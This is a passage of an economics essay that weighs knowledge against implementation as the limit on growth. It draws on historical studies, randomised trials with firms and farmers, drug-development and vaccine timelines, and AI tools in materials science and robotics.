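| Juhász and colleagues | Technical books in Japanese | Industries for which British inventions were more or less useful | Productivity growth 1.2 points a year faster per standard deviation |
| Moser and Voena | Permission to use German patents | Areas of chemistry that licences affected more or less | 20% more American invention |
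| Iaria and colleagues | Loss of access to foreign research | Scientists who relied on foreign or domestic research | About 30% fewer papers |
| Lin | Household farming in China | Provinces over time | About half of farm output growth, 1978–84 |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | French reforms in Germany | Occupied and unoccupied territories | Urban share 12 points higher after 19 years of French rule, with a wide margin of error |

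Only the Chinese study measures production directly. For Japan, Juhász and colleagues had no production figures and estimated productivity from trade data. The Chinese reform raised output in a whole sector by perhaps 16 to 34% in six years, while the Japanese figure of 35% is a gap that opened between industries over 25 years. If books had helped every Japanese industry equally, comparing industries would have shown no effect. National figures provide a rough check. Growth in Japanese GDP per person rose from 0.6% a year in 1870–85 to 1.4% in 1885–1900. This made the country about 13% richer by 1900 than it would have been at the old rate, though books can hardly have caused all of that gain.

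On these numbers, changing the rules had a larger and faster effect than supplying knowledge. This fits the implementation view, but the effect was large partly because collective farming had worked so badly. A country that already had better rules would have gained less. The effect was also faster partly because farmers could respond to new incentives by the next harvest, whereas a Japanese reader of a spinning manual first had to build a mill.

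### Knowledge and the capacity to absorb it

The Japanese case is hard to interpret, mainly because the government translated books while it was reforming the state, and each effort supported the other. A land tax introduced in 1873 paid for schools and foreign teachers, and by 1884 Japan collected about eight times as much tax per head as China. But the idea for the tax came from an official who had earlier translated a book on economics. So even if the books caused the industrial growth, they might have had little effect in a country without Japan's schools and tax revenue.

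Economists call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. A simple equation describes it:

growth = a + b × K + c × I + d × K × I

Growth is *a* when people have neither access to the knowledge nor institutions that allow them to use it, *a + b* with the knowledge alone, *a + c* with the institutions alone, and *a + b + c + d* with both. If *b* and *c* are small and *d*, the extra growth from having both, is large, then supplying either one alone does little, and growth can't usefully be attributed to one or the other.

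Japan and China provide rough examples of countries with reformed institutions, technical books, or both. Before 1884, Japan had many of the reforms but few of the books, and its industry hardly grew. Once it had both, industry grew quickly. China under Mao had the books without the institutions. Its stock of technical books rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, yet income per person was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950. Juhász and colleagues conclude that books were probably necessary for development but not sufficient. But China is an extreme case. The disaster of the Great Leap Forward would have wiped out the gains from almost any new knowledge, so the comparison is weak evidence about countries with ordinary corruption or weak courts.

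The gains from better institutions in France and China may in turn have depended on available knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues think the French reforms produced gains only after 1850, when people could use their freedom to adopt new industrial technology. Chinese families who took over their own plots in 1980 already had fertiliser to put on them.

A convincing test would need many places that differed in both respects. For Japan, researchers could divide the prefectures by school attendance before the technical books appeared, because later attendance may itself reflect industrial growth. They would then measure how much faster high-scoring industries grew than low-scoring ones, before and after the books arrived. If this gap widened by 5 points a year in prefectures with high attendance and by 1 point in the others, the interaction would be 4 points. National reforms that affected every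 prefecture and industry equally would drop out of the calculation.

Even then, schooling might stand in for something else, such as wealth or a good harbour. Edwards identifies this mistake in an earlier study, which had found that French reforms worked better in parts of Prussia that were culturally closer to France. The study measured closeness mainly by how few Protestants lived there. But the more Protestant occupied counties lay further east, where the economy was already less developed. Once Edwards took account of longitude, the apparent interaction between the reforms and culture disappeared.

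The choice between absolute and percentage changes can also create or hide an interaction. After 1914, the output of the more productive half of scientists fell 5 to 15 times as much in absolute terms as that of the other half. Iaria and colleagues take this as a sign that better scientists make more use of frontier research. But if the better scientists had been publishing ten times as many papers as the others, a 30% fall in both groups' output would have meant that they lost ten times as many papers. The absolute loss matters for total scientific output, but only a larger percentage fall would show that the better scientists depended more on foreign research.

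Interactions also take a lot of data to measure. In a study with four equal groups (neither, knowledge only, institutions only and both), the margin of error for the interaction is twice as large as for the average effect of knowledge. Detecting an interaction of the same size therefore takes four times as many observations, and 13 or 19 German territories are too few. In a deliberate trial, researchers can recruit enough firms and randomly assign some to get advice, some a loan and some both. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the advice will go mainly to the firms best able to use it.

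## Field experiments that gave knowledge to firms and farmers

Several teams of economists have run randomised trials with working businesses. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to 17 textile firms near Mumbai. The firms wove cotton cloth in 28 plants and averaged about 270 employees each. The consultants recommended 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as servicing machines regularly, recording why they break down and tracking stock.

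The consultants spent a month studying each plant in the trial and gave its managers detailed recommendations. In a randomly chosen group of plants, they stayed another four months to help carry them out. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, report that this extra help raised output by 9.4% and total factor productivity by 16.6%, compared with the plants that received only recommendations. Workers scrapped less cloth, looms stood idle less often and firms stored less yarn. Profits rose by about $325,000 a year per plant. The consulting would normally have cost a firm about $250,000, so it would have paid for itself in about nine months. The exact gain is uncertain because there were so few firms, and a 2011 draft by Bloom and colleagues put the productivity gain at 11%.

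According to Bloom and colleagues, the firms had not acted earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some owners had never heard of certain practices, while others thought they didn't need quality control because their cloth was as good as their neighbours'. Competition did not force badly run firms to close, partly because well-run rivals had too little management time to expand.

But the consultants offered the same information to 66 firms, and only 17 agreed to take part. Those that refused mostly said that they didn't need help or that senior managers couldn't spare a day a week. The firms that joined had similar assets and management scores to the others, but they may have been more willing to change. If so, the results overstate how much consultants could help a typical firm.

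### Recommendations with and without help

Both groups of plants received the knowledge, so the 16.6% gain measures the effect of help with using it. Bloom and colleagues tracked the share of the 38 practices that plants used:

| | Before the trial | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and four months of help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Recommendations only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The share of practices in use rose by 12 percentage points in plants that received only recommendations, and had risen by 38 points by August 2010 in plants that also received help. The recommendations probably had some effect by themselves, because more than 100 other plants around Mumbai did not change their practices on average between 2008 and 2011. If productivity rises in proportion to the number of new practices, the recommendations alone raised it by about 8% and the full programme by about 24%. This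 is a rough guess, because plants without help typically left out the more complex practices.

These results fit Hausmann's claim that experienced people can pass on know-how that a manual can't. Many directors doubted the recommendations at first, so the consultants tried the easiest changes in one part of a factory. The directors agreed to more once they saw the results. An AI could write the recommendations cheaply, but it is less clear that it could win a sceptical owner's trust or persuade a foreman to hold a meeting every morning.

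When the economists returned in 2017, the plants had dropped many of the new practices, usually because a manager had left, the directors were too busy or few other firms used the practice. The averages in the table suggest that the gap between the two groups had narrowed from 20 points to 14, but Bloom and colleagues, who adjust for each plant's starting score, estimate that it stayed at about 20. They also estimate that output per worker was 35% higher in the firms that had received help, though they lacked the detailed production records needed to calculate TFP again.

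Owners copied the practices to their other plants, but few practices spread to other firms, although a competitor could have adopted them for much less than the price of a consultant. For nine years, then, useful knowledge in this industry stayed within the firms that had it, even though nobody had patented it.

### Workers who lose from a better method

*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with football manufacturers in Sialkot, Pakistan. A traditional football has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a press. Some of the sheet is wasted because regular pentagons, unlike hexagons, do not fit together without gaps. The researchers invented a way of cutting that wastes less and gave it to a random group of manufacturers. Nearly all of them stood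 to gain, but after 15 months few were using it.

The researchers suspected that the problem was how firms paid their workers. Most cutters earned a fixed amount per panel and nothing for saving material, and the new method slowed them down at first. Suppose a cutter who earns $5 a day works 10% more slowly for 30 days while learning, and so loses $15. If the new method then saves $2 of material a day, the owner gains $500 over 250 working days, and the cutter gets none of it. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* reports in its abstract that some workers protected their wages by misinforming owners about the value of the technology.

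To test this explanation, Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment among the firms that already had the technology. At each firm, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they knew how to use it. The payment was small for the firm, but it significantly increased adoption. In the example, it would be about $125, far more than the $15 the cutter loses. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that worker and manager ability, firm size and football quality did not explain which firms adopted it.

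This is good evidence that incentives inside a firm can stop it from adopting a profitable idea. However, the demonstration tied to the payment also showed owners that the method worked, so some may have adopted it because they finally had reliable information. A trial could separate the effects of incentives and information by paying some workers without a demonstration and arranging demonstrations without payment.

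The obstacle was also cheap to remove. If the owners had understood what was happening, they could have paid the cutters themselves, and a clever adviser might have suggested it. The case supports the implementation view on technical knowledge, but it also suggests that knowledge of how to organise the change was scarce.

### Buying fertiliser at the right time

Many farmers in western Kenya don't buy fertiliser even when it appears to be profitable. *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2010) suggests that they put off buying it after harvest, when they have cash but don't need it yet. By the time they need it, they may have spent the money or no longer want to spend it.

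Suppose fertiliser costs $100, fetching it takes time and trouble worth another $10, and it adds $150 to the next harvest. A somewhat impatient farmer values future gains and losses at 80% of present ones. The extra harvest is worth $120 to him today, so he is willing to buy. But the trouble of fetching it next month feels like only $8 today, so he sets the money aside and waits. Next month he may be more impatient and value the future at 60%. The extra harvest then seems worth only $90, and he spends the money on something else.

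Free delivery immediately after harvest removes the reason to wait. The same offer a month later would not help this farmer, because $90 is still less than the price of the fertiliser. In trials by Duflo and colleagues, many farmers bought fertiliser when offered a small, temporary discount, free delivery just after harvest, but later discounts had less effect. When farmers could choose between price schedules, many picked one that encouraged them to buy early. This suggests they knew they might not have the money later, whether because of their own impatience or demands from relatives.

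J-PAL's *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* reports that farmers who took part did not use more fertiliser in later seasons. If the programme had worked by teaching them that fertiliser was profitable, they should have kept using more. The trial is therefore good evidence that information about fertiliser was not the main thing these farmers lacked. American farmers, by contrast, switched to hybrid corn fastest where it was most profitable.

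The solution still depended on a fairly subtle idea. Duflo and colleagues calculate that a small early discount on fertiliser would benefit farmers more than a heavy subsidy, which would encourage some to use too much. But the idea would have a lasting effect only if someone repeated the offer and organised the deliveries every season.

### AI advice for small firms

The Indian consulting cost the researchers about $75,000 per plant, even at a large discount. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested an AI adviser that cost a few dollars per person. They recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including fast-food shops and poultry farms, and gave half of them a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners received a standard business guide,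 a kind of help that had made little difference in earlier studies.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profits. But it made businesses that had been performing below the median do nearly 10% worse, and may have made those above the median do about 15% better. The 95% confidence interval for that gain just includes zero, but the difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

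*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in 2026, finds that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose to implement different parts of it. If an assistant suggests cutting prices, advertising more and buying a generator, the result depends on whether the owner can tell which suits the business. The published version drops the first draft's explanation for the gap between the groups, which was that weaker entrepreneurs seemed to have sought help with harder problems.

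A better model might reduce this problem by asking more about the business and recommending only one thing. The trial can't show whether this would work, because it tested only one model, which much stronger ones have since replaced. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* reports that 80% of the participants had never used generative AI. Otis and colleagues also surveyed businesses for only two months after giving them the assistant, so they would have missed any benefits from its advice that took longer to appear.

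A newer trial produced much larger gains by supplying a different kind of knowledge. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Kim, Kim and Koning ran an experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups. McAulay reports that both groups received the same AI tools and technical training. The treated firms also learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. They found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times the control group's, although they did not seek to hire more people and wanted about 40% less outside investment.

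This experiment changed what firms knew but not their access to technology, so it is close to the ideal test of the knowledge-scarcity view. The scarce knowledge was about how to use AI, so the result also shows why the two views are hard to separate. A typical start-up probably gained much less than the average suggests, because the largest increases in revenue were in the top tenth. Suppose 90 firms each earn $10,000 and 10 firms each earn $100,000. If only the top 10 improve, to $271,000 each, total revenue becomes 1.9 times as large.

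Results for more ordinary firms are promising but less detailed. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (Pereira-Lopez, 2025) describes a trial with 168 small and medium-sized Czech firms, two thirds of which could attend workshops on using ChatGPT and other tools. *AI for social good* (Marsheck) reports that profits grew at Czech firms with this kind of training compared with similar firms, but the research is still under way. It also describes a trial on a Chinese shopping site where an AI chose training materials for new sellers based on their performance. These sellers had higher revenue than sellers who received no training. The AI saved them from having to work out which lesson they needed, though it did not answer questions or invent a strategy.

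A British trial that runs until the end of 2026 is testing different ways of getting small and medium-sized firms to use AI (Aristidou 2025, *AI Adoption*). It measures revenue and employment as well as the number of AI tools that firms adopt, so it may provide better evidence on whether wider use of AI makes these firms grow.

### Farm advice by phone

Researchers have tested simpler phone advice services for farmers much more thoroughly than chatbots. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, studied 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India during the launch of a service that now reaches millions. An opinion article about the service, Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, estimates that each dollar spent on it can produce $9 to $15 in farm profits. That estimate comes entirely from places that had too much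 rain in 2021, so it is less convincing than a similar estimate from the whole sample would be. According to the article, the benefits vary from season to season.

Devex counts more than 15 randomised trials of digital advice in eight countries and cites a meta-analysis that found higher crop yields overall, though some services had little effect. AgriFocus Africa's *Harnessing the benefits of digital agriculture for smallholder farmers in East Africa* describes six text-message programmes that reached 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. Their effects were modest, but text messages are so cheap that even a small effect can justify the cost.

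There is much less evidence on whether AI advisers do better. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five of them in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, which answer questions by voice or text and combine language models with farming manuals and data on weather, soil and markets. In a study of 800 farmers, the share who would enthusiastically recommend the service was about 60 percentage points higher than the share who were unhappy with it. But farmers can like an adviser that doesn't improve their harvest, and the experience of the Kenyan entrepreneurs shows that people may even lose money by following advice they asked for.

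Several trials now under way will measure harvests. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* covers 600 Kenyan villages over two growing seasons and tests an adviser called Farmer.Chat. Some farmers, chosen at random, watch a video meant to encourage them to learn and change their methods. Researchers can therefore compare the effects of advice, encouragement and both together, and test directly for the kind of interaction that was hard to measure in Japan. Another trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, covers 317 villages and runs until the end of 2027.

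### From a few firms to an economy

The obstacle was different in each of these trials. An AI adviser could supply information anywhere, but it could not have paid the football cutters or delivered fertiliser. The average effect of better advice therefore depends on how common each obstacle is, which no trial has measured across a whole economy.

A transfer of business can also look like growth in a trial. Suppose ten kiosks in a town each sell $100 of goods a day. Five receive good advice, and each takes $10 of daily sales from a different unadvised kiosk. The advised kiosks now sell $110 each and the rest $90, so comparing the two groups would suggest that advice raised sales by 22%, although the town's total has not changed. This is a bigger risk with shops and start-ups that compete for customers than with the Indian weavers, who produced more cloth partly by scrapping less of it.

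An experiment can also underestimate the effect of knowledge if untreated firms copy the treated ones, because both groups then improve. Few practices spread between the Indian firms, so this probably mattered little there. It could matter much more for farmers, who can see their neighbours' fields.

Even a real gain in productivity may take time to raise national output. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the published Indian follow-up, the firms with full support had cut their workforce by a quarter and had 26.7% more looms per employee. The economy benefits from the smaller workforce only if the people who left find productive work elsewhere.

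Suppose an industry produces 15% of a country's output and every firm in it achieves the 16.6% rise in TFP. National output would rise by about 2.5%, before any additional investment. Spread over ten years, this gain would temporarily add about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth.

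## Case evidence from laboratories, clinical trials and factories

If physical experiments limit how fast people can use new ideas, the limit should be clearest in medicine, because companies must test every new drug on people before they can sell it. Biologists first choose a target, usually a protein that seems to cause or worsen a disease, and chemists design a molecule that acts on it. After tests in cells and animals, Phase I trials check the drug's safety in a few dozen people. Phase II trials look for signs that it works in a few hundred patients, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results.

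*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long each stage took between 2000 and 2018, what it cost and how many drugs passed. The last column gives newer success rates from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost per candidate (millions of 2018 dollars) | Share that pass, 2000–2018 | Share that pass, 2014–2023 |
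|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in cells and animals | 31 | 12 | 68% | – |
| Phase I | 17 | 7 | 60% | 47% |
| Phase II | 27 | 21 | 36% | 28% |
| Phase III | 26 | 89 | 66% | 55% |
| FDA review | 16 | 3 | 88% | 92% |

One in eight drugs that enter Phase I reaches the market on the older figures, and one in 15 on the newer ones. Some of these failures are commercial, since companies also drop drugs that work but seem unlikely to beat a rival's. Failures are the main reason that drugs are so expensive to develop. Sertkaya and colleagues put the direct cost of a successful drug at $173 million. Including the cost of failures raises this to $516 million, and including the return that investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879 million. Deloitte, a consultancy, estimates an average cost of $2.67 billion per drug for the 20 largest drug companies in 2025, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier.

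Trials have also become slower. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025. The average time to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. The gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), even though trials became slightly less complex. So part of the delay comes from hospitals looking for patients or companies deciding whether to continue, rather than from how fast a disease responds to treatment. A better understanding of biology would not remove these waits. IQVIA sells services meant to shorten them, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them.

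### If discovery took no time

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated that chemists needed about 4.5 years to get from a target to a finished molecule. Animal tests, trials and review took another nine. If AI cut the 4.5 years to nothing and nothing else changed, the drug would arrive after 9 years instead of 13.5, a third sooner. If clinical development took ten years, as it did in 2025, the total would fall from 15.5 years to 11, or 29%.

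This would be a one-off gain. Every drug would arrive 4.5 years earlier, but the number of new drugs each year would eventually return to about its old level unless more candidates could get through trials.

A higher success rate has a different effect, because companies then need to test fewer candidates for each drug that reaches the market. At the 2000–2018 rates, they need eight candidates in Phase I for each such drug. About 4.8 of them reach Phase II, 1.7 reach Phase III and 1.1 reach the FDA. Multiplying these numbers by the length of each stage gives the time one team would need to test the candidates one after another. Multiplying them by the usual number of volunteers in each phase (about 100, 470 and 1,890) gives the number of trial volunteers for each successful drug.

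| | Candidates in Phase I per approved drug | Years of trials and review, one candidate at a time | Volunteers per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates of 2000–2018 | 8 | 27 | 6,300 |
| Phase II success doubles to 72% | 4 | 16 | 4,800 |
| No candidate ever fails | 1 | 7 | 2,500 |

The team can look for its next molecule while it tests the current one, so instant discovery would bring its first success forward by only 4.5 years. Doubling the Phase II success rate would bring it forward by 11 years. Companies actually test many candidates at once, so they don't wait the 27 years in this example, but the comparison shows that better thinking would help more by raising the Phase II success rate than by speeding up discovery. Drugs often fail in Phase II because their target turns out not to matter much in patients. Researchers don't know enough about which targets matter, and so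 far they have learned this mainly by testing drugs on people.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020 several companies developed Covid-19 vaccines in under a year, when the previous record was about four years. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January, and within two days Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the final design of their vaccine.

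| Step in the development of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making the first batch and preparing the trial | 13 January – 16 March | 63 |
| Phases I and II, until Phase III began | 16 March – 27 July | 133 |
| Phase III, until the first results | 27 July – 16 November | 112 |
| Further safety data and FDA review | 16 November – 18 December | 32 |

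A perfect vaccine designer could have saved two days out of 342. But the design was quick only because others had already solved the difficult problems. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to stop the body from attacking injected mRNA. Researchers working on MERS, a disease related to COVID-19, later found how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. If the pandemic had started in 2000, a shortage of ideas would have held up an mRNA vaccine for years.

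Much of the time saved came from running steps in parallel. Moderna began Phase II before Phase I had finished, and manufacturers produced millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. A company would not normally take that risk. If it spends $500 million on doses for a vaccine with a 50% chance of success, it can expect to waste $250 million in order to sell a few months earlier. Shortening a pandemic by a few months is worth far more than that to a government. The United States paid Moderna almost $1 billion for development and in August ordered 100 million doses for $1.5 billion. It also promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for the same number of doses if its vaccine succeeded.

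Regulators helped by reviewing data as it arrived and letting companies combine trial phases, but they kept some delays on purpose. The FDA wanted safety data covering at least two months after the second dose for half of the volunteers, so Pfizer could not apply as soon as it had its first results.

The epidemic made the trials faster. Pfizer and BioNTech recruited about 43,000 people, gave half of them a placebo and waited for enough to fall ill. Their final analysis had 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the same number of cases would have taken about ten times as long to appear. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug can't be sped up this way, because patients decline slowly and researchers have to follow them for a year or more.

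The testing was worthwhile even though the January design was right. The German company CureVac also made an mRNA vaccine against the spike protein, and in 2021 it turned out to be only 48% effective. Nobody could have reliably predicted on a computer in January 2020 which of the two would work better.

After Covid-19 vaccines were authorised, they still had to be delivered. The American government had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 but reached about 3 million. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, although the method for making the vaccines was well known by then.

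The vaccines are strong evidence for the implementation view, because money, organisation and flexible rules cut years from the process, while the speed of research hardly mattered. They also show that many of the usual delays can be avoided. Making, testing and reviewing them still took about 300 days, even though governments would pay almost anything to go faster. That is probably close to the minimum for a vaccine tested in this way, though deliberately infecting volunteers might have shortened it further.

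### AlphaFold and drugs designed with AI

Biologists used to need months or years of laboratory work to find the shape of a single protein. AlphaFold, which learned from about 170,000 shapes determined experimentally over five decades, has now predicted more than 200 million. Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used it submitted over 40% more new experimental structures to the public database. Better predictions led to more experiments, probably because a good guess at a protein's shape makes laboratory data easier to interpret, although some of these researchers may have been more productive anyway. Even if AlphaFold caused the whole 40% gain, that gain is far smaller than the thousandfold increase in known or predicted shapes, as Benjamin Jones's formula for research with bottlenecks would predict.

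The evidence on AI-designed drugs is newer and based on small samples. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed Phase I in the latest three years, a much higher share than among comparable drugs developed without AI. In Phase II, they did about as well as the comparable drugs. Roland argues that this is still progress, because their Phase II results would have been worse if AI had merely pushed weak drugs through Phase I. If Phase I success rose from 47% to 75% across the industry and later success rates stayed the same, 10.6% of drugs entering trials would reach the market instead of 6.7%.

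An earlier count by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues had similar results. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase I and 4 of 10 had passed Phase II. With only ten drugs, the true Phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so even a doubling of the success rate could go undetected. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, describes an objection to the Phase I figures, which is that most AI projects have used familiar targets and chemistry, and these are less likely to cause safety problems whoever designs the molecule. Roland likewise notes that most drugs in the IQVIA analysis act on known targets.

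Results for individual drugs are similar. Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the target for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease, and to design the molecule, and had a candidate about 18 months after choosing the target. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo lost 20. This is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 people and the margins of error overlap. Also in 2025, Recursion dropped a drug that its AI had matched to a disease of the brain's blood vessels, because longer-term data did not confirm early signs of a benefit. The drug furthest along is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment that succeeded in Phase III in late 2025. People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, because its designers relied on physics simulations as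 well as machine learning.

Deloitte says that AI has not yet reduced the cost or duration of drug development and has probably helped to raise the cost per drug. Drugs that reached the market in 2025 had usually entered trials around 2015, when hardly anyone was designing drugs with AI, so Deloitte's figures are a poor guide to what today's much stronger models will achieve.

### Ten times as many candidates

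In Cowen's example, ten times as many good drug ideas would have to wait for approval. According to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*, the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, compared with about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024 and 25 a year in the 2000s. Ten times the 2018–2024 rate would be about 500 a year.

If companies had many more drugs to test, the main obstacle would probably be finding patients for the trials that the FDA's rules require, rather than the FDA's own review. Ten times as many drugs at current success rates would need ten times as many volunteers, and companies already struggle to find enough. Review takes 16 of the 117 months in the first table, most drugs that reach it are approved, and companies already pay fees that let the agency hire more staff.

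Better prediction could reduce the number of trials needed, but the table of volunteers shows a limit to how much this can help. If AI could identify every failure in advance, each successful drug would need 2,500 volunteers instead of 6,300, so the same number of people could test about 2.5 times as many successful drugs. Testing ten times as many would also require trials to shrink to about a quarter of their present size.

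Better drugs could make that possible. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is proportional to

1 / (size of the effect)²

so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. But a small trial misses rare side effects. If 1,000 people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. With 250 people, it could be 12 in 1,000. Regulators might accept that for a fatal cancer but not for hay fever.

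Models also can't predict drug approvals very well yet. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a 2026 review, describes a model that, about 80% of the time, ranks a drug that wins approval above one that doesn't. But its most useful inputs include the results of earlier trials, the company's record and previous approvals, so it can help an investor choose between drugs already in trials but can't replace those trials.

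### Changing the rules of evidence

Regulators have begun to ask for less evidence, or for different kinds. In 2022 the United States dropped its legal requirement for animal tests, and in 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace many of them with computer models and human cells. Roland mentions the FDA's draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency would normally accept one decisive trial with supporting evidence, instead of the two it had traditionally wanted.

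Sertkaya and colleagues count about three Phase III trials for each drug. If companies ran only one of the usual size, the number of volunteers per approved drug would fall from 6,300 to about 4,200. That is a bigger reduction than doubling the Phase II success rate would achieve, and it requires no new science. It would save less time, since companies often run these trials in parallel.

However, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of looking effective in one trial and a 0.06% chance of doing so in two, so relying on a single trial lets through 40 times as many useless drugs unless they are ruled out by the supporting evidence. Better predictions might provide some of that evidence, so AI and reform could each make the other more useful. The historical studies had great trouble measuring this kind of interaction.

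Companies can also save time without lowering standards. In a platform trial, several drugs share one placebo group and one network of hospitals, and a new drug can join without a new trial. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* assumes 37 months for a combined Phase II and III, based on a trial for the nerve disease ALS, compared with 6.7 years for separate trials. The difference is 3.6 years, almost as much as instant discovery would save. Someone had to invent this design, but using it mostly requires companies to cooperate when they would rather run their own trials.

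### New materials and automated laboratories

Materials science has no equivalent of the FDA, so it is a better test of whether experiments themselves are the limit. In November 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its AI system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth making. Other researchers had already made 736 of these independently. The same day, a group in Berkeley, California, described the A-Lab, in which robots mix and heat powders while AI chooses the recipes and identifies the products. The group reported that in 17 days the lab made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted.

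At that speed, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt all 380,000 crystals. Predicting crystals had become so easy that making and testing them was clearly the slow part. Making a crystal shows only that it exists, and somebody still has to find out whether it conducts, lasts and can be produced at a reasonable price.

Chemists soon disputed how much either project had discovered. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful. Many closely resembled known materials, and others contained radioactive elements too rare for practical use. A group including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They thought its software had misread X-ray measurements of known compounds, in which different atoms share the same positions at random, as evidence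 of new, perfectly ordered ones. The Berkeley group replied that it had mainly wanted to show that a laboratory could run without people.

The critics' case is convincing on novelty, but it doesn't show that automated laboratories are useless. The robots worked, but the interpretation of the results was wrong. Interpretation is mental work that better AI or an experienced chemist could improve, so good judgement was scarce even in an automated laboratory.

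The most impressive figures on AI and materials came from a 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described more than 1,000 scientists at a large American company and reported that an AI tool helped them discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. Leading economists praised the paper and many people cited it. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The figures are therefore unusable as evidence, and no comparable study has measured AI's effect on a whole industrial laboratory.

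How much robots could speed up research depends on whether experiments have to wait for one another. Take a project with 100 experiments, each of which needs two days of handling and ten days for cells to grow. One technician would need 200 days for the handling alone. Unlimited robots that work almost instantly could run all 100 experiments at once and finish in ten days. But if the experiments come in ten rounds, each dependent on the results of the last, the project would take 100 days even with those robots. More robots wouldn't shorten it further, but an AI that needed only five rounds would cut the time to 50 days. The speed of the outside world, the first limit on Amodei's list, sets the length of each round, while intelligence affects how many rounds are needed.

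### Robots on a production line

Outside the laboratory, most physical work is limited less by waiting time than by the number of workers. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind announced a model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that humanoid robots from the American company Apptronik used the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked metal brackets out of loose piles and sorted them into containers, with a 96% success rate.

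This is hard for a machine because the brackets lie at every angle, and robots in car factories traditionally repeat fixed movements. But 96% may not be enough for a production line. If it means 96 of every 100 brackets, about a third of containers holding ten brackets would have at least one mistake, and a person would have to find it. The test was a proof of concept. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, points out that Google did not publish the number of attempts, the length of the test or the speed of the line. Without the speed, outsiders cannot work out whether the robots are cheaper than workers.

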